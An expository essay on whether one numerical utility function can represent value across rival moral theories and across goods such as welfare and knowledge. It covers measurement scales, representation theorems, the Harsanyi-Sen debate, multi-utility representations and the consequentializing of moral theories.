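# Whether One Number Can Measure Value Across Moral Theories, Welfare and Knowledge

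## What it means to measure value with one number

In ethics and decision theory, measuring value means using numbers to express how good outcomes are. A scalar utility is a function that gives each outcome one real number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use such functions to assess policies, and decision theorists use them to compare risky options. Philosophers disagree about whether one such function could serve people who hold rival moral theories, and about whether it could cover goods other than welfare, such as knowledge and well-founded confidence.

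In one imaginary future, A, people are very happy but understand little of the world. In another, B, they are less happy but understand much of it. On scales from 0 to 100, A has welfare 90 and knowledge 20, while B has welfare 70 and knowledge 80. These figures are stipulated, since there is no agreed way to measure a society's welfare or knowledge. If someone gives A an overall score of 50 and B an overall score of 60, the scores might mean only that B is better. They might also mean that B is better by a definite amount, or that B contains a fifth more value than A.

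### Rankings before numbers

All of these readings presuppose a betterness ranking, the relation "at least as good as" between outcomes, or between gambles over outcomes. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, argues that ethics should start from such comparisons. He imagines a thirsty person who wants water, Coca-Cola and beer. Her host can't work out what to pour from a full list of her wants, because the list doesn't rank them. Similarly, someone can agree that happiness and knowledge are both good and still have no view about which of A and B is better.

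A comparison also needs a respect in which things are compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes value comparison as a three-place relation between two items and the consideration that matters. Future A is better with respect to welfare and Future B with respect to knowledge. These judgements do not conflict, but it is hard to say which future is better overall.

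Two conditions matter most when attaching numbers to a ranking. The ranking is transitive if, whenever one outcome is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. It is complete if, of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls a ranking that is transitive but incomplete a preorder, and points out that no single function can represent one. Of any two real numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so any scores given to two outcomes would imply that one is better or that they are equally good, even when neither is true.

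In *Lessons from economics*, Broome says that a value function represents a betterness ranking if it gives one outcome a higher number than another exactly when the first is better. He treats betterness as generally more fundamental than value, and as a better starting point for an argument. On that approach, a score of 60 for Future B only records how B compares with other outcomes.

### Kinds of scale

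If one function represents a ranking, many others do too. What the numbers mean depends on which changes to them lose no information. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by this test. He wrote after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and had failed to agree. Three of his types of scale are relevant to value.

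| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What has meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Order and ratios of differences | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Order, ratios of differences and ratios of amounts | Length |

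An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30 degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that this is because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, and 140 is not twice 86. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. The rise from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius is three times the rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 54 and 18 degrees, which is also three to one. Length has a true zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

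For Futures A and B alone, an interval scale gives no more information than an ordinal one, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order. The scales differ once there is a third outcome, such as a bleak future with a score of 10. On an interval scale, the 40-point step from the bleak future to A is four times the step from A to B. That comparison has no meaning on an ordinal scale. The claim that B contains a fifth more value than A needs a ratio scale, which requires a zero point that is not just a convention.

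The difference between scales matters when outcomes are uncertain. A gamble with a three-in-four chance of Future B and a one-in-four chance of the bleak future has a probability-weighted average score of 47.5, which is below A's 50. Squaring every score gives A 2,500, B 3,600 and the bleak future 100. The three futures keep their order, but the gamble now averages 2,725, which is above A's score. Anyone who ranks gambles by their average score therefore needs more than an ordinal scale.

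Adding scores across people raises a separate difficulty. A welfare score of 90 for a whole population suggests that the welfare of many people combines into one amount, and Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks whether wellbeing can be summed. Masses and lengths can be, but the hardness of diamond and that of talc do not seem to have a sum, and neither do the time at which someone wakes and the time at which she drinks her coffee. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel replaces numerical utilities with the properties they are supposed to represent, which lets a theorist distinguish a real change in wellbeing from a change in the unit of measurement.

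### Welfare, value and choiceworthiness

Welfare is how well lives go. Broome uses "better for" a person broadly, to cover anything worth having for that person, so kayaking is better than mountain climbing for someone who finds it more thrilling. Overall value is how good an outcome is altogether, and it may depend on more than welfare, such as how equally people share it or how much they know. Future A has more welfare than Future B, but whether it has more overall value depends on whether knowledge counts separately and how much it counts.

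Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge is separate from welfare. On an objective-list view, welfare consists of several distinct goods, and knowledge could be one of them. Someone who holds that view would have to avoid counting B's knowledge twice, in both its welfare score of 70 and its knowledge score of 80.

Broome objects that economists use the word "utility" both for a person's good and for the value of a function that represents her preferences, though people can prefer what is worse for them. In *Ethics out of Economics*, he says he preferred brushing his teeth thoroughly to brushing them quickly, even though his dentist had begun to hint that thorough brushing was wearing them out. A scalar utility, by contrast, represents betterness. Using one doesn't require assuming that welfare is all that matters, or that people prefer what is good for them.

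Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, all its reasons considered. It applies to options, whereas betterness applies to outcomes and gambles over them. Broome describes a case in which the two differ. A river will soon flood one side of a valley or the other. Flood-control works would leave every farmer modestly prosperous after paying a tax for them. Without the works, the farmers on the flooded side will be ruined and the others, with fewer competitors, will grow rich. Broome sets the details so that building the works is clearly better. But each farmer is optimistic about her own side and prefers the gamble, so they all oppose the works. Broome is inclined to think that the government should not build them, even though building is better. He sees no contradiction in this, because anyone who believes in democracy must sometimes think that the majority should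 get its way even when another option is better.

A critic could answer that overriding a unanimous population makes an outcome worse, so the ranking should take it into account. The ranking would then still match what we should choose, but only because more counts as part of an outcome. Similarly, when the health service can save only one of two patients, Broome thinks it may well be unfair to choose solely by which of them would go on to have the better life.

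### Three separate questions

Doubts about measuring value with one number come from at least three places, and settling one of them leaves the others open.

Whether any function represents a given ranking is a mathematical question, and representation theorems state conditions under which one does. Completeness and transitivity are not enough in general. Broome cites the leximin ordering, which compares two distributions of welfare by their worst-off person, then by their second worst-off if the worst-off are equally well off, and so on. It ranks every pair of distributions, but no value function represents it.

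The numbers that represent different theories or goods may not share a unit. Suppose that one theory counts only welfare and another counts only knowledge. The welfare theory favours option A by 20 points, and the knowledge theory favours option B by 60. Each function works within its own theory, but the larger number does not show that the knowledge theory has more at stake, because the points belong to different scales. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories unit-comparable when it is meaningful to say that a difference on one is some number of times as great as a difference on the other. The two functions, taken separately, do not determine that number.

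The same gap can arise within a single theory that values both goods. Let overall value be welfare plus *k* times knowledge, so that A scores 90 + 20*k* and B scores 70 + 80*k*. B is better whenever *k* is greater than one third. If *k* is 1, B scores 150 and A scores 110. If someone then marks knowledge out of 10 instead of 100 and leaves *k* alone, B scores 78 and A scores 92, although neither future has changed. The value of *k* has to come from a judgement about how much knowledge matters, even when both scales run from 0 to 100 and so appear to share a unit.

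There may be no single ranking for a number to represent. Some philosophers think that certain pairs of outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes a more basic doubt from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who denies that anything is simply good. A fountain pen, a logic book and a film are each good in some way, but she finds no single property of goodness that they share. If she is right, the question of whether A or B is better has no answer until someone specifies in what way.

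People often argue as if an answer to one of these questions settled another. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the side and diagonal of a square to show that two things can be compared even if they lack a common unit. The two lengths are incommensurable because no length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times, but the diagonal is still longer. Similarly, even if welfare and knowledge lack a common unit, one future could be better than the other overall. The ratio of diagonal to side is also exactly the square root of two, which is a real number, so this ancient kind of incommensurability doesn't rule out a function whose values are real numbers.

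### Two senses of "theory-neutral"

A measure is theory-neutral if people who hold different moral theories can use it without assuming that one of them is right. They might share only its form. Broome recommends that ethics take from economics "form and not substance". Economists wrote the axioms of utility theory for the relation "the person prefers one thing to another", which Broome replaces with "one thing is better than another". A hedonist can use the same form to rank outcomes by pleasure, and someone who values learning can use it to rank them by knowledge, but their functions rank A and B differently. Even the form is not fully neutral, because a theory that leaves some outcomes unranked does not fit a single function.

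Sharing content is far more demanding because it requires one ranking that all parties accept. People who count only welfare and people who count only knowledge disagree about how to rank A and B, although both would rank a future with welfare 95 and knowledge 85 above both A and B.

Ruth Chang has challenged the principle behind this kind of agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pluralism, she argues that extra pleasure may fail to improve a life even when every other good stays the same, because it can leave the life unbalanced. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance is then another dimension of value, and that the life has become worse on that dimension. Their reply saves the principle but makes it less useful, because the more dimensions there are, the fewer pairs of futures there are in which one is at least as good as the other on all of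 them.

### One value or many

Value monism holds that there is only one fundamental value, and value pluralism holds that there are several. Monism predominated for most of the history of philosophy, although Blum counts only a few contemporary defenders. For a monist about welfare, knowledge matters only as far as it makes lives go better. The welfare scores already include that contribution, so A is better, by 90 to 70. A pluralist who values knowledge for its own sake must also weigh it against welfare.

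That work may still produce a ranking. Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called it an "utterly baseless" assumption that people can weigh two considerations rationally only by finding a third that both have in common. People weigh beauty against expense without treating either as a form of the other. In Michael Stocker's example, which is close to the choice between the two futures, someone compares the pleasure of lying on a beach with the understanding gained from discussing philosophy. She can ask which would be the better way to spend the day, and she can often answer easily. James Griffin proposed that there can be a "super-scale" without a "super-value". On this proposal, people rank goods by their worth to a life, and the quantities are derived from the ranking.

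Elinor Mason, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on pluralism, finds it hard to see what worth to a life could be if it is not a super-value. Her worry has less force against someone who uses numbers to represent a ranking. A function can take welfare and knowledge as separate inputs and return one score without implying that both produce some third thing. But it is still fair to ask the pluralist what makes the ranking correct. The idea of a day better spent does not by itself determine how much understanding makes up for losing an hour of sun, just as the idea of a better future does not determine *k*.

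Monism does not guarantee a complete ranking either. Chang, citing John Stuart Mill, points out that a single value can vary in quality as well as quantity, and that differences in quality may make two instances of it incomparable. Mill held that intellectual pleasures are higher in kind than bodily ones. A hedonist who agrees with him cannot decide which future is better from the welfare scores alone, because the people of Future B, who understand so much more, may get more of their 70 points from the higher pleasures.

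## When a ranking can be turned into a number

Suppose someone has ranked every outcome against every other, without cycles. Whether a function can represent the ranking depends first on how many outcomes there are. If they are countable, meaning that a list could include them all even if it never ended, some function always represents the ranking.

We can build a utility function by listing the outcomes in any order and giving the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The utility of each outcome is the total weight of the outcomes worse than it. If outcome A is better than outcome B, everything worse than B is also worse than A. A's total also includes the weight of B itself, so A has the higher utility. Equally good outcomes have the same outcomes below them and therefore the same utility.

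Suppose a ranking puts Future B above Future A, and A above the bleak future. If the futures are listed in the order A, B, bleak future, their utilities are 1/8 for A, 5/8 for B and 0 for the bleak future. Reversing the list raises A to 1/2 and doesn't change the other two. The gap between A and B shrinks from 1/2 to 1/8 although the ranking is the same, so only the order of these numbers carries information.

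### Outcomes too numerous to list

If welfare and knowledge can each take any value from 0 to 100, including values that no fraction expresses, no list could include every combination. In 1954, Gérard Debreu found the condition under which a complete and transitive ranking of such outcomes can be represented by numbers. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2021) formulates the condition as requiring a countable set of reference outcomes such that, whenever one outcome is better than another, some reference outcome is no better than the first and no worse than the second. A ranking by the sum of welfare and knowledge meets this condition, because outcomes whose two scores are both fractions can serve as the reference outcomes.

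The better-known version of Debreu's theorem, which *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) restates, applies to continuous rankings. A ranking is continuous if small enough changes to two outcomes never overturn a strict ranking between them. Every continuous, complete and transitive ranking has a continuous utility function if the space of outcomes is second countable, a technical condition that the plane satisfies.

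A lexicographic ranking compares futures by welfare first and uses knowledge only to break exact ties. Someone who thinks that no gain in knowledge could justify any loss of welfare might rank futures this way. The ranking is not continuous. A future with welfare 90 and knowledge 100 is better than A, but if its welfare falls to 89.999, it is worse than A. Although the ranking is complete and transitive, no function represents it.

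To see why, suppose that a function *u* did represent this ranking. Take any welfare level *w*. A future with welfare *w* and knowledge 100 is better than one with welfare *w* and no knowledge, so *u*(*w*, 100) is larger than *u*(*w*, 0), and the numbers between these two values form an interval for *w*. Now take a higher welfare level *v*. Even with no knowledge, a future at *v* is better than any future at *w*, so the interval for *v* lies entirely above the interval for *w*. The intervals for different welfare levels therefore never overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, so we could pair each welfare level with a different rational. But the rationals are countable and the welfare levels between 0 and 100 are not, so this pairing is impossible and *u* cannot exist.

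This argument does not assume that *u* is continuous, so it also rules out discontinuous functions, contrary to the suggestion in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) that they can represent lexicographic preferences over two goods.

This argument assumes that welfare varies continuously. If welfare came only in whole numbers, the function "welfare plus knowledge divided by 101" would represent the ranking, because knowledge could add at most 100/101, which is less than one point of welfare. Another option is to keep the two scores as a pair instead of merging them. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) traces a literature in which Peter Fishburn and others replaced the single number with a list of numbers.

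### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Debreu's functions represent only order. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get an interval scale by ranking gambles as well as outcomes. They were answering economists who doubted that utility could represent more than order. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces that doubt to positivism, which required every meaningful statement to have clear conditions for verifying it. It credits Frank Ramsey with the original idea behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

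The theorem has four axioms, which here concern betterness. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles as well as outcomes. The other two, for any gambles P, Q and R, are:

- **Continuity.** If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is better than Q, and some other gamble between P and R is worse than Q.
- **Independence.** P is at least as good as Q exactly when a given chance of P, and otherwise R, is at least as good as the same chance of Q, and otherwise R.

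*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that the axioms have many versions, and that they need the further assumption that a compound gamble, whose prizes are themselves gambles, is as good as a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances.

For gambles over finitely many outcomes, a ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when there is a function *u* such that P is at least as good as Q if and only if

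Σ P(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ Q(*x*)*u*(*x*),

where P(*x*) is the chance of outcome *x* under P. The better gamble is the one with the higher probability-weighted average, or expected utility. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that another function does the same job only if it equals *au* + *b* for some positive number *a* and some number *b*. Utility is therefore on an interval scale.

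We can find these utilities by calibration. Suppose the best future has welfare 100 and knowledge 100, the worst has 0 of each, and we assign them utilities of 1 and 0. We then compare Future B with a gamble that yields the best future with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The gamble is better than B when *p* is close to 1 and worse when *p* is close to 0. Independence implies that raising *p* always improves the gamble, and continuity rules out a jump from worse to better, so the two are equally good at exactly one value of *p*. That value is B's utility. Suppose it is 0.75, and that the same method gives A a utility of 0.55.

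The same two judgements fix the value of gambles between A and B. Under independence, we can replace A and B with the gambles that match them. An even chance of A or B then becomes a 65 per cent chance of the best future, because 0.65 is the average of 0.55 and 0.75. Every gamble reduces in this way to some chance of the best future, and a higher chance is better.

If we assigned 10 and 110 to the worst and best futures, instead of 0 and 1, A would get 65 and B would get 85, and every gamble would rank the same way. The theorem does not determine B's original value of 0.75, because someone else could satisfy every axiom and be indifferent between B and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best future and a 60 per cent chance of the worst.

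The continuity axiom excludes a whole-number lexicographic ranking when we extend it to gambles by comparing average welfare first and average knowledge second. A future with welfare 90 and knowledge 100 is better than A, and A is better than the worst future. But even a tiny chance of the worst future lowers average welfare below 90, so no gamble between the other two is better than A. A utility function can therefore represent the ranking of outcomes, but no utility function ranks the gambles correctly by their average utility.

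### Whether utility measures goodness

Using calibration to work out how much knowledge matters requires assuming that a future worth a 75 per cent chance of the best is 75 per cent of the way from worst to best in value. The general assumption is that the better gamble is the one with the greater expected good, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. If overall value is welfare plus *k* times knowledge, B scores 70 + 80*k* and the best future scores 100 + 100*k*. Given the assumption, B's score must be 75 per cent of the best future's, which is true only if *k* is 1.

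The main dispute about it concerns individual welfare. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about a fixed population. Suppose that the rankings of gambles by how good they are for each person, and by how good they are overall, all satisfy the axioms. Suppose also that a gamble is better overall whenever it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. Then the sum of people's expected utilities represents overall goodness, provided each person's utility function has a suitable scale. Harsanyi thought this proved utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of welfare. Amartya Sen disagreed and, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report, called the result "primarily a representation theorem".

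An example illustrates Sen's point. Suppose two people's lives can each have welfare of 0, 36 or 100, and for each person a life at 36 is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of a life at 100 and a 40 per cent chance of a life at 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the utilities of these lives are then 0, 0.6 and 1. If both people live at 36, welfare sums to 72 and utility to 1.2. If one lives at 100 and the other at 0, welfare sums to 100 and utility to 1. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is therefore higher for the equal outcome, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare favours the unequal one. Harsanyi's sum is prioritarian in this case because it gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

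Harsanyi could reply by asking in what sense a life worth a 60 per cent chance of the best life is only 36 per cent of the way up the welfare scale. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's complaint that Sen would use people's utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare, which Harsanyi called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen answered that his welfare numbers came from introspection about welfare levels and the gaps between them, and needed no gambles to give them meaning.

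John Weymark developed the objection formally. Anyone who prefers the welfare figures can take their square roots before averaging, and the result ranks every gamble as expected utility does. The theorem singles out *u* only among functions whose plain averages rank gambles, and Weymark saw no reason why a measure of welfare must have that property. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005), he accepted that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it vindicated Harsanyi.

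Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "welfare" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, but not if it refers to volume, and ordinary talk of bigger and smaller packages doesn't settle which is meant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern drew a similar comparison with temperature, which was only an ordering until thermometry narrowed the permissible scales. Greaves also quotes Broome, who doubts that people have a "clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative". On her account, Harsanyi was entitled to make "welfare" precise by tying it to gambles, because there was no independent quantity for him to get wrong.

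If Greaves is right, a prioritarian may make "welfare" precise in another way and describe the same ranking as prioritarian. Much of the dispute is then about words, as she says, but disagreement about the ranking itself is not. Whatever "welfare" means, someone who thinks the unequal outcome is better has to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions, the equal weights, or the judgement that a life at 36 is worth a 60 per cent chance of the best.

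Dietrich (2025) also takes Sen's side. *Welfare vs. Utility* treats utility as a combination of welfare and a person's attitude to risks in welfare, and argues that Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism once welfare has its own measure. The same distinction could apply to Future B. A cautious judge who sets *k* at 1/2 thinks B is about 73 per cent of the way from the worst future to the best, but might still accept a gamble between those two futures in place of B only if the chance of the best was at least 75 per cent. A utility of 0.75 for B would rank gambles correctly by that judge's standards, but inferring *k* from it would give 1 instead of 1/2.

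### Several functions instead of one

Both Debreu's theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's assume completeness, which many philosophers and economists doubt. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of gambles without it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001, journal version 2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed how to represent an incomplete ranking in full. They kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, under which if each gamble in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the gambles the two sequences approach. Such a ranking has a multi-utility representation, which is a set of utility functions such that P is at least as good as Q exactly when the expected utility of P is at least as high as that of Q on every function in the set. If P has the higher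 expected utility on one function and Q has the higher on another, the two gambles are unranked.

Suppose someone values futures by welfare plus *k* times knowledge, and is sure only that *k* lies between 1/4 and 1. Each value of *k* in that range gives one utility function. Scores change in a straight line with *k*, so two options that rank the same way at both ends of the range rank that way throughout it. The table adds Future A+, which is Future A with one more point of welfare. For each option, the last two columns give the chance of the best future that would make a gamble between the best and worst futures exactly as good as that option.

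| Future | Score if *k* = 1/4 | Score if *k* = 1 | Matching chance if *k* = 1/4 | Matching chance if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 110 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| A+ | 96 | 111 | 0.768 | 0.555 |
| B | 90 | 150 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Best | 125 | 200 | 1 | 1 |

A+ is better than A, and B is unranked against both. Calibrating B now gives a range instead of a single number. B is better than a gamble with a chance of 72 per cent or less of the best future, worse than one with a chance of 75 per cent or more, and unranked against any gamble in between. The functions should be kept along with these ranges, because the ranges for A and A+ overlap almost completely even though A+ is better on every function.

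The set can express doubt about a ranking as well as gaps in it. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) interprets a multi-utility ranking as the preferences a person holds with confidence. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, ask how a planner should combine the rankings of people who reserve judgement. If two advisers both accept every *k* from 1/4 to 1, a planner who adopts only *k* = 1 never contradicts them when they agree that one option is at least as good as another, so the usual Pareto principle allows this choice. But the planner then ranks B above A, which neither adviser does. Kurata and Nakamura add the principle that if nobody thinks one option is at least as good as another, the planner must not think so either. Together, the two principles require the planner here to keep the advisers' whole set, apart from differences of scale.

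When a ranking doesn't cover gambles, a multi-utility representation is easy to find. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) cites a result of Özgür Evren and Efe Ok that every transitive ranking has one, complete or not. One such representation has a function for each outcome *z*, which gives 1 to every outcome at least as good as *z* and 0 to the rest. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, it scores at least as high on all of these functions. If *x* is not at least as good as *y*, the function for *y* gives 0 to *x* and 1 to *y*. Even the lexicographic ranking has a multi-utility representation, though it needs uncountably many functions.

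Rankings of gambles are harder to turn into numbers. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) proved that independence and a weak continuity axiom are enough for a numerical representation when the space of gambles has countable dimension. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) showed that a characterisation for countable sets of outcomes fails for uncountable ones, which answered a question Dubra and colleagues had left open.

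Other theorists drop transitivity as well. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a result of Kazuhiro Hara and colleagues, who kept independence and used a collection of sets of functions instead of a single set. One gamble is then at least as good as another if every function in at least one of the sets ranks it at least as high.

### A single number for an incomplete ranking

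Someone who needs a single number can still use a Richter-Peleg function. It gives equal numbers to equally good outcomes, and a higher number to the better of two outcomes whenever the ranking puts one above the other. The drawback is that it also gives numbers to outcomes the ranking doesn't compare, so a higher number doesn't always mean that the ranking puts that outcome above the other. In the example, setting *k* to 1/2 produces such a function. It respects every comparison on which all the functions agree, but it also scores A at 100 and B at 110, which puts B above A. Setting *k* to 0.3 is equally permissible and puts A above B, by 96 to 94.

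At *k* = 1/3, A and B receive the same number. Mukul Majumdar and Amartya Sen emphasised in 1976 that nobody can tell from such a function whether two outcomes are equally good or unranked.

This may not matter for choosing. Whatever scores highest on a Richter-Peleg function is undominated, meaning that no available option is better. Gorno and Monteiro also prove that, for any menu, some Richter-Peleg function gives its highest score to all the undominated options and only those. But the function has to change with the menu. On a menu of A+ and B, both are undominated, so they need equal scores. The same is true of A and B. A single function for both menus would then give A+ and A equal scores, although A+ is better.

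Aumann had made a similar claim about gambles in 1962, that any undominated gamble has the highest expected utility on some function of this kind. The theorem was false as first stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by assuming either that finitely many functions define the ranking or that the ranking satisfies a stronger continuity condition. Every ranking of the kind that Dubra and colleagues studied has at least one such function.

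Gorno and Monteiro found the exact condition under which any ranking has a Richter-Peleg function. With countably many outcomes, the only requirement is that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict step. With uncountably many, the ranking must also meet a requirement that generalises Debreu's. Countably many groups of equal-ranking outcomes must separate every better outcome from every worse one, if necessary after adding imaginary outcomes to the ranking.

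Some ethical rankings fail this requirement. One such ranking compares endless sequences of generations, each with welfare between 0 and 1. It ranks one sequence at least as high as another if, after swapping finitely many generations, the first gives every generation at least as much welfare as the second. The ranking follows two principles, treating generations equally and counting every improvement, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function respects both principles. Gorno and Monteiro show that this is equivalent to the ranking having no Richter-Peleg function. Yet Lars-Gunnar Svensson had proved in 1980 that some complete rankings of the sequences respect both principles. With finitely many generations, a real-valued function can respect both, because total welfare does.

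## Rewriting moral theories as rankings of outcomes

Many moral theories do not begin with a ranking of outcomes. Some list duties, such as keeping promises and not killing, and others define right acts as those a virtuous person would perform. Before a number could represent such a theory, someone would have to turn it into a ranking. Philosophers call this consequentializing, which means ranking outcomes so that an act is right under the theory exactly when it leads to the best available outcome.

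Rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes is called consequentializing, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right exactly when no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarians rank outcomes by total welfare, but consequentialists can rank them in other ways. James Dreier, Jennie Louise and Douglas Portmore have used this freedom to argue that every plausible moral theory, or nearly every one, has a consequentialist counterpart on which the same acts are right.

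### Building the ranking

Suppose a theory includes the rule that breaking a promise is wrong, even when it would produce as much happiness as keeping it. To consequentialize the rule, we first need to describe outcomes broadly enough to include the promise. Utilitarians tend to think of an outcome as whatever an act causes. Consequentializers include everything that would be true if someone performed the act, so the outcome of breaking a promise includes the fact that the person broke it.

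The next step is to make that fact count against the outcome. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes Dreier's method, which is to take the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore 2007) describes much the same method. An outcome in which someone breaks a promise then ranks below an otherwise similar outcome in which she keeps it.

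Dreier points out that this leaves open how much weight a broken promise has. If people may break promises to prevent a disaster, the weight is limited. If the rule is absolute, avoiding broken promises has lexical priority, so no gain in happiness makes up for breaking one.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Many people think he should keep his promise. But however much weight the ranking described so far gives to a broken promise, two are worse than one, so it favours the outcome in which Abe breaks his. Consequentializers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs ranks highest for him. A bystander's ranking can still put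 that outcome lower.

Abe's ranking may also have to change over time. Suppose he can avoid breaking two promises next month only by breaking one today, and the rule still forbids breaking today's. His ranking must then treat breaking today's promise as worse than breaking both of next month's. S. Andrew Schroeder argues in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that someone who accepts the rule may reasonably find such a ranking hard to believe.

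A shortcut, which Portmore calls the Footian Procedure after the philosopher Philippa Foot, avoids the question of weight by ranking the outcome of every act that is right on the theory above the outcome of every wrong alternative. If all these comparisons can be combined into a single ranking, that ranking is certain to give the same verdicts as the theory.

### Brown's test

Campbell Brown worked out when a moral theory can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. In his model, an outcome is a possible world, meaning a complete way that things might be. A choice situation consists of an agent and a finite set of worlds that she could bring about, and a theory specifies which of those worlds are right. The theory can be rewritten as a ranking if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds on which the right worlds in every situation are those at least as good as every alternative.

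Brown proves that a theory passes exactly when it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** The same options are right for any two agents who face the same set of worlds.
- **No moral dilemmas.** In every situation, at least one option is right.
- **Dominance.** If *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one situation, *y* is wrong in every situation that includes *x*.

To show that the conditions are sufficient, Brown builds the ranking from choices between two worlds. He counts *x* as at least as good as *y* if *x* is right when *y* is the only alternative. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one world in each pair is right, so the ranking is complete.

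To prove transitivity, suppose for contradiction that *x* is right against *y* alone and *y* is right against *z* alone, but *x* is wrong against *z* alone. In a choice among all three, *x* is wrong by dominance, because *z* is available. If *y* were right, dominance would make *x* wrong whenever *y* is available, but *x* is right against *y* alone. So *y* is wrong too. Likewise, if *z* were right, dominance would make *y* wrong whenever *z* is available, but *y* is right against *z* alone. All three options are therefore wrong, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas.

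Only one ranking can fit, because any two rankings disagree about some pair of worlds, and the verdict on that pair rules one of them out. Agent neutrality ensures that the same ranking fits everyone.

A rule against breaking one's own promises violates agent neutrality. If Abe had to choose between a world in which only he breaks a promise and a world in which only Bert does, he should choose the world in which Bert does, while Bert should choose the world in which Abe does. No single ranking can put each world above the other. A theory on which everyone should minimise the total number of broken promises would satisfy agent neutrality, but it would require Abe to break his promise if that would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs.

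Absolute rules can violate the condition against dilemmas. Suppose someone has promised two friends to be in two different cities at noon. If breaking a promise is always wrong, everything she can do is wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many worlds always has at least one world at the top, so some option is always right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, so his claim does not need to cover them. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, with *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, so that every option has a better alternative. This reproduces the dilemma, but no real-valued function can represent a circular ranking.

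### Where dominance fails

Satisficing theories permit any act that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. In Brown's example, an act is right if its outcome has at least 0.8 times the total well-being of every alternative. The table shows two situations and labels each world by its total well-being.

| Available worlds | Lowest acceptable total | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100, 120 | 80 |
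| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

The worlds with totals of 100 and 80 are the same in both situations. When the alternative is 120, the 100-world is right and the 80-world is wrong, so a ranking that matches these verdicts must put the 100-world higher. When the alternative is 60, both are right, so both must be at the top and therefore equally good. No ranking can put the 100-world above the 80-world and also rank them as equally good.

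Satisficers use total well-being as a measure, but choosing the highest total doesn't reproduce their verdicts. Brown treats "the good" as a theoretical term, like "phlogiston" in eighteenth-century chemistry. It names whatever ought to be maximised, if anything ought to be. A satisficer has to say that there is no such thing as the good in that sense, though she can agree with utilitarians that a world with more well-being is better in the ordinary sense.

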